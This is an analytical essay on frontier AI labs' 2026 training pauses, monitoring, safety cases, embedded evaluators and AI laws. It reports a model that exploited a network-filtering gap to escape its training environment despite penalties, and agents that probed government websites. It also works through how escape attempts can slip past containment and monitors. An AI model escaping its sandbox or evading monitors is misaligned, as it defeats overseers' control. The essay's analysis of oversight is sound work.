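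Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to use the smaller ones to observe how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and collect more evidence of alignment. This order is sensible because finding a fault in a small run is cheaper and safer. But some behaviour may appear only in larger runs, and OpenAI didn't specify what result would be good enough.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own post, staff carry it out. By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could cut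 off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and described the safeguards for releasing it. Customers were using the model by 11 September, so the highest warning level in OpenAI's framework delayed the release by a few weeks at most. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the framework permits release once the safeguards are good enough, but it does show that "Critical" doesn't mean "too dangerous to sell".

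### OpenAI in September 2026

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. It began on 20 September, after a model found a gap in the network filtering of its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

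The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause had begun five days before it was announced, so only the announcement followed the disclosure by hours.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This promise was uncontroversial, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI's decision to abandon the affected run was more informative. The training had already penalised this kind of escape, but the model tried it anyway. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI would start a new run with more measures to discourage it, which meant losing at least some of the work already done. If OpenAI had wanted only to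 appear cautious, it could have patched the network and continued.

OpenAI ended its eleven-day pause on 1 October. It now gives frontier training runs no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. These lasting changes are a better reason to take the pause seriously than its length. Condon reports that OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

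### Anthropic's two training delays

Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused some training for several weeks over the summer. According to Nolan, the pause came with a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person, and a default ban on most outgoing internet traffic from the company's computing clusters. In April, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, though training on existing environments could continue.

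The November decision was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic delayed until January what Amodei called "the pretraining of our next model", which it would otherwise have started at least six weeks earlier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his wording on LessWrong, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training. Some reports, including Eadicicco's, instead described a pause in releasing models, as did the headline of Nolan's article for Fortune, although the article itself describes a delay in training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the models Anthropic already sells stay available. Starting later will probably delay this one model's release, but Anthropic didn't promise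 to hold back any model it had already trained.

Amodei says Anthropic waited because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. The old pause clause would have required something close to this. But Anthropic waited by choice, and it can choose differently next time. Its policy still promises delays only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all being careful. Anthropic probably didn't have a clear lead, because Amodei describes US companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

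He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. If the lead over a rival is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, and six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, so a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. These are upper estimates, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

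Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In his paragraph on the delay, Amodei names security and alignment as the things to improve but gives no measure of when they are good enough. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met its standard, even though they will be able to see whether it waited.

### What a 7% rise in the shares shows

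Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. That is about $70 billion for a company worth about $1 trillion. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to seriously harm the business, or they expected something else to outweigh the harm.

The rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't measure what the delay will cost. At the third-quarter rate, the company takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 20%, getting it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, a small fraction of the $70 billion rise in market value. Other things could have moved the price more than the delay did. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen a long way from their first-day close. Nolan also reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread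 over the weekend.

The rise makes delays weaker evidence of sincerity, because it suggests that a delay may not cost a company money. Anthropic couldn't have known how investors would react, so this delay is still some evidence that it was sincere. But if investors regularly reward such announcements, careless companies will want to make them too.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents this as a small first step toward a speed limit. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and the process speeds up.

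A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow and much more when it is fast. Suppose each model takes a certain number of days to produce its successor, and the wait is added to that. The number of generations in a year would be:

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

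A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 model generations a year, however fast the research became. The legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested would allow about four to six. At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day experiment will hardly slow the company down. It is useful because it establishes the habit of waiting and gives staff two weeks to notice a problem before the new model influences the next one.

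The rule has obvious gaps. The previous model can keep doing research during the wait. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company could avoid a rule like this by improving its models in many steps that each seem too small to count.

### Safety cases as a test for restarting

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a way to decide when to end one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear unpredictably in AI models, which makes a rigorous argument difficult. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff should operate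 them, and how to investigate model misbehavior.

In a safety case for restarting a training run, a company might argue that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that the environment would stop it if it did, and that monitors would catch any attempt that got through. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, the company could use results from smaller runs to estimate how likely the model is to try, have specialists attack the environment, and plant test cases to check the monitors.

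Suppose a model tries to escape 50 times during a run, the environment stops 99% of attempts, and the monitors catch 90% of the rest. The company should expect 0.05 undetected escapes per run, or about one in every 20 runs. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an attempt sophisticated enough to get past the environment may well get past the monitors too. If the monitors catch only half of the attempts that get through, the company should expect an undetected escape in about one run in four. A good safety case would have to address how the safeguards might fail together, rather than just list them.

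The September incident tested all three claims. The model tried to get out despite the penalty in its training, and the environment didn't stop it. But 北京商报 reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that the staff who review alarms received it three minutes later. OpenAI could have used this to decide which parts of its argument needed repair before it restarted.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. This is a real improvement on being "confident", but the rigor of a safety case depends on who can reject it. If the managers who want a run to continue also judge the argument for continuing, the document may mostly record a decision they had already made. OpenAI could make its safety cases more convincing by setting the standard before a run begins, letting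 someone outside the team reject the case, and publishing at least a summary.

### Short, self-judged and convenient?

Critics have doubted nearly every one of these pauses. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the summer's changes were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than the case-by-case slowdowns seen so far. He also thought serious measures to prevent harm still seemed to be missing.

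The pauses were short. When Anthropic updated its roadmap in May, the target date for its broad security effort was July 2027, so six weeks can bring forward only part of that work. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why Anthropic might not want a much longer delay. If AI has, hypothetically, an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Amodei reasons similarly. He considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which its critics dispute.

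Relying on the companies' own judgement is a bigger problem than the length of a pause. 刘 quotes Chinese internet users who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could verify that it had finished strengthening its systems. Some suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

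Young's reply works best for a pause that the company announces in advance. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause after it had ended, and at least part of Anthropic's summer pause was also over when the company announced it. Employees could still contradict a false account afterwards, but nobody outside the companies could watch for a breach. Anthropic's November delay is easier to check because the company announced it about a month before the earliest restart.

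A shortage of computing power may be another motive for pausing. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A company that is short of chips gives up less by pausing training, since it can use some of them to serve customers. This doesn't show that OpenAI paused for that reason. The pause in September followed a specific breach, and OpenAI's new monitoring uses computing power, which would be a strange addition if the aim was to save it. Companies could largely settle the question by publishing how they used the freed chips during each pause.

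OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to pause. Investors were disappointed with its growth in the second quarter, when its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to 刘. OpenAI said the work on its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". Yet its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one. Customers were paying for models it had already trained. Any loss from a training pause would come later, if the pause delayed the next model or allowed a rival to release one first.

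### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Nolan counted it as only the second leading developer to reveal one, after OpenAI. The other three leading developers hadn't announced a comparable halt by then. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence about how careful they were, because a company can pause without announcing it or avoid the need for a pause by preparing better.

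Meta, Google and xAI have all held back models or features, but none did so to stop a model from reaching a dangerous level of ability. Meta postponed the largest of its Llama 4 models in 2025, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, so the delay seems to have had nothing to do with safety. The other two restricted features after public scandals. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and xAI restricted image editing in Grok in January 2026 after users made sexualised pictures of real people.

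As written, Meta's 2025 framework is the strictest of the five about stopping, but observers can't tell how Meta would apply it until one of its models comes close to the threshold.

### Slowing down together

Each pause gave rivals a chance to catch up, so both companies have asked for rules that would slow everyone at once. They had raised the idea before. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. An analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, to leave time for alignment work.

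The incidents in the summer of 2026 made the idea much more popular. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it. In September he warned that laboratories might have to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. Siddiqui reports that Altman told his staff that month that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but admitted that some might refuse.

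Amodei's plan that autumn had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly combined collective action by laboratories with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them. OpenAI promised to follow with concrete proposals on pacing.

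Both companies published more on 30 November. Amodei wants a law with speed limits, including the wait before a new model can help build the next. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, explains that developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't specified the threshold or how to pass.

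A time limit is easier to verify, because an inspector only needs to know when a company finished one model and when it started using that model to build another. But it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. OpenAI's approach would slow a company only where its safeguards are too weak, but everyone would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

For that, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and has published how its own scores changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

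perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If it gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate this. But the score mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without improving its predictions at all, so a threshold in perplexity alone would miss some of the dangers that led to the pauses in August and September.

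Publishing such scores also lets rivals see how close they are, which makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But that model leaves out safety agreements, and these scores would be part of one.

Altman's doubts, as Siddiqui reports them, suggest that the main obstacle is making reluctant companies comply. Competitors who privately agree to delay products may also break competition law, which is presumably why Anthropic asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable. Government could solve both problems, but Condon reports that Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he believes that would help China. Competition from China also limits how long American companies could pause together. If their lead is six to twelve months and Chinese developers keep working, a three-month joint pause would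 use up a quarter to half of it.

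## Outside checks and legal duties

The companies made all of these decisions themselves, but directors, employees, outside evaluators and governments can object. How useful these groups are depends on what they can see and what they can force a company to do.

### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public interest against profit. Delaware law makes this duty hard to enforce. A court will accept a director's decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve of the decision. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In practice, the status lets directors give up profit for safety without losing a lawsuit, but it rarely obliges them to. A company can also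 drop the status, as xAI did in 2024. The public found out when CNBC reported it the following year.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check, because the trustees can replace a majority of the board and have no money at stake. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees' shares carry no vote on most other matters. Their main power is to dismiss directors, which is a drastic response to one bad decision about one model. Anthropic's safety policy also gives them smaller powers, such as ordering an outside review of a risk report.

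Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. Many of those employees presumably own shares, which would give them a financial reason to side against the trustees.

The filing's cover states the directors' duty to balance interests, but Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In his reading, the company tells investors that it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but that any slowdown has to involve the whole industry, and it presents using AI to speed up AI research as the core of its business plan. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on its own. Either the filing understated the company's willingness to slow down, or Anthropic considers six weeks too short to count as a slowdown.

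The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors of the main OpenAI company and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter duty than Anthropic's directors have. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can also require the company to halt a release.

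On paper, this committee has more direct power to stop a model than anyone else outside management at either company. Its weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began. The Foundation also owned about 26% of OpenAI then. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth about $325 billion, though new investment has probably diluted it. A delay that hurt OpenAI would therefore hurt the Foundation too, whereas Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing if Anthropic delayed a model.

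Alphabet and Meta have no comparable body, and their founders hold most of the votes.

### Staff who report a breach

Employees see far more than trustees do but can't force the company to act, so they need someone to report problems to and protection for doing so. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The officer, now co-founder Sam McCandlish, helps decide whether safeguards are adequate, so an employee who thinks one of those decisions broke the policy would have good reason to go straight to the board.

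OpenAI's exit agreements show why the rule on non-disparagement matters. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After press reports, OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. In October 2024, it published a policy on raising concerns.

California's SB 53, the 2025 statute on frontier AI, gives some of these promises legal force. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager with power to fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents.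 An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected breach of the law, so it doesn't help if the danger is legal. Contractors aren't covered employees, and outside evaluators who work on site don't seem to be either.

In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had the protection of the general whistleblower directive since August 2026.

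### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced its first, the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, question staff and follow decisions about the model's release. They can also check whether the company is keeping its commitments. An ordinary outside tester typically gets a nearly finished model for a short time, and would not learn, for example, that managers had overruled a researcher who raised concerns.

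In October, Anthropic gave similar access to six people from the non-profit METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't block publication of their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

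Who pays the evaluators is an obvious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than any other customer. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

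The fee probably matters less to Accenture than the relationship. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could embarrass Accenture with those clients.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose Anthropic's goodwill and still fund its work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent, because its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. He also thinks METR is too small, and that Anthropic could revoke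 any authority it has.

The last objection is the most serious. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and only while Anthropic gives it access.

Gyges is less convincing on whether METR can be critical. METR (2026) judged in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because it relied on a small and poorly worded staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR's staff have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and, working with Redwood Research, in OpenAI's. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

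Evaluators bring some security risk, which grows as they learn more of a company's secrets and become more attractive targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment so far took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

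METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear answers that a computer or person can grade. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's best score has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

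Scores from unreleased models made a big difference in judging whether AI progress had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. But the internal models continued the faster trend, which outsiders who track releases would have had to wait months to see.

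METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though this is very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled, the other 20% alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Staff felt much more productive than these figures suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with a doubling in the overall pace of research, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run.

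Readers have to take a lot of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that McCandlish admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

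The reason is plausible, and if it is true, publishing could make the race more dangerous. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason. A second evaluator with the same access, or a government official with the right clearance, could check METR's conclusions without revealing anything to rivals. Congress could do this without a new law by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested with Mowshowitz's support.

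Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, since METR could have reported a percentage. This is the clearest evidence for Gyges's complaint that the company decides what its evaluators may examine.

METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

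### What the August report left out

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

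The public sentence was accurate if the estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was also misleading, because a reader would have guessed that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. It's hard to see how admitting that the company might be above 2 would have helped a rival. At least 200 employees were entitled to read the full report, but the public learned about the difference from METR.

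The difference mattered because a doubling in speed can cross Anthropic's AI-research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review of another part of the same report, had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The later team could see raw data on how Anthropic trains its models, which is much more sensitive, so the heavier redaction doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become less open. Still, readers can check less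 of the later review, which took eleven weeks, than of the earlier one, which a few people completed in a short time.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the AI-research threshold. METR published its findings three days later, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, read them as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model hadn't met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to its filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

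Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on expected progress is sensible because a doubling has already happened by the time it shows up clearly in the data. It also avoids the false precision of setting a threshold at exactly 2 when the best outside estimate runs from 1.3 to 3. But the policy's promises about delay apply to particular models, so Anthropic still has to say which ones it considers covered.

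METR may have prompted the declaration, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it was close, and had probably seen METR's conclusions before they were published. The coming share sale may also have prompted it. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suing over a risk report is harder. Anthropic's warning to investors was also more candid than the version it gave the public in August.

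### Three laws

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers the leading developers:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as California | Assess and reduce severe risks, test models and secure them |
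| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

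The main duties in the two state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fines alone would not deter such a company, but a public finding that it had broken the law could drive away customers and staff.

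The European fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it grows with the company, but with a delay. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue is about $77 million for the first nine months of 2025 and about $1 billion for the same months of 2026. A fine imposed in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover. When a company grows thirteenfold in a year, even a fine proportional to turnover can be far smaller than what the company gains from a breach.

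The Commission can also demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale. A sales restriction would probably worry a developer more than the fine. The Commission has had these powers for only four months and has not fined a frontier developer, though it reportedly plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

In an early test of California's SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law over the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, and no penalty seems to have followed. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so an outside group with a good argument can do little except publicise it.

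SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Developers must report a stolen model or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. They might not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody.

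### Can a company rewrite its own duty?

SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, which appears to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. The company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

A company can probably avoid breaking the law by withdrawing a safety promise before acting against it, and the public may not hear about the withdrawal until afterward. Suppose a company's framework promises a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research. If the company skips the wait on 1 March with the promise still in place, it has broken the law. If it deletes the promise on 28 February and skips the wait the next day, it probably hasn't, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons by 30 March.

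The framework must still cover a list of subjects, including how the company secures its models, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. A company also can't use a later change to excuse an earlier breach. But the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a framework could describe a weak approach to every subject and still comply.

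SB 53 may encourage weak frameworks, because only specific promises now create legal liability. xAI's numerical limit on lying was easy to check, so everyone could see when xAI broke it a few months before the law took effect. A lawyer today would probably advise xAI not to publish a number.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed the pause clause from the voluntary policy on 24 February 2026, but the clause was not in the framework that the law required Anthropic to follow.

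Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind. According to Mowshowitz, he says the compliance framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. If he is right, this is a serious gap, because Anthropic's AI-research threshold is mostly about internal use. A company could meet SB 53's requirement to describe how it thinks about that risk without committing to any particular action.

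Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, and he has a point. Having a second document lets a company try things it might fail at. If everything in the voluntary policy were legally binding, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have removed the most ambitious parts, and the public would have lost goals such as the secure research lab.

But SB 53 already provides flexibility by letting a company change its framework whenever it can give a reason. Amodei's argument explains why Anthropic wants some goals outside the law, but not why the legal document should have no firm rule on internal use. Anthropic could move a few promises it is confident of keeping into the compliance framework, starting with the 14-day wait if the trial goes well.

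Amodei also points out that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular. That support probably carried some political risk, and it makes it less likely that the company planned from the start to get around the law, but it doesn't affect whether the compliance framework is too weak.

Part of SB 53 applies even to the voluntary policy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it, in any document. A legal challenge to the August risk report would probably fail, because the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A challenge might succeed against a company that invented test results in a voluntary report.

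The European law depends less on what companies promise. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not its own framework mentions it, so rewriting the framework doesn't remove the duty. But to enforce this duty, the Commission has to show that a company's measures were inadequate, which is much harder than showing that it broke a specific rule.

### Washington's power over releases

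The US government has no statute like these, but in 2026 it exercised more direct control over models than California or the EU. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the result is licensing in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

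Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. For an online service with customers and staff from all over the world, this requirement can amount to a ban.

Unlike the other checks, this one lets officials examine a model before release and take it off the market in a day. But outsiders can't tell what standard the officials apply, so companies can't prepare to meet it. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government with this much discretion could block a safe model to punish a company, or approve a dangerous one to stay ahead of China.

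The government has taken a softer approach to evaluators. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives those evaluators no legal right of access.

### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

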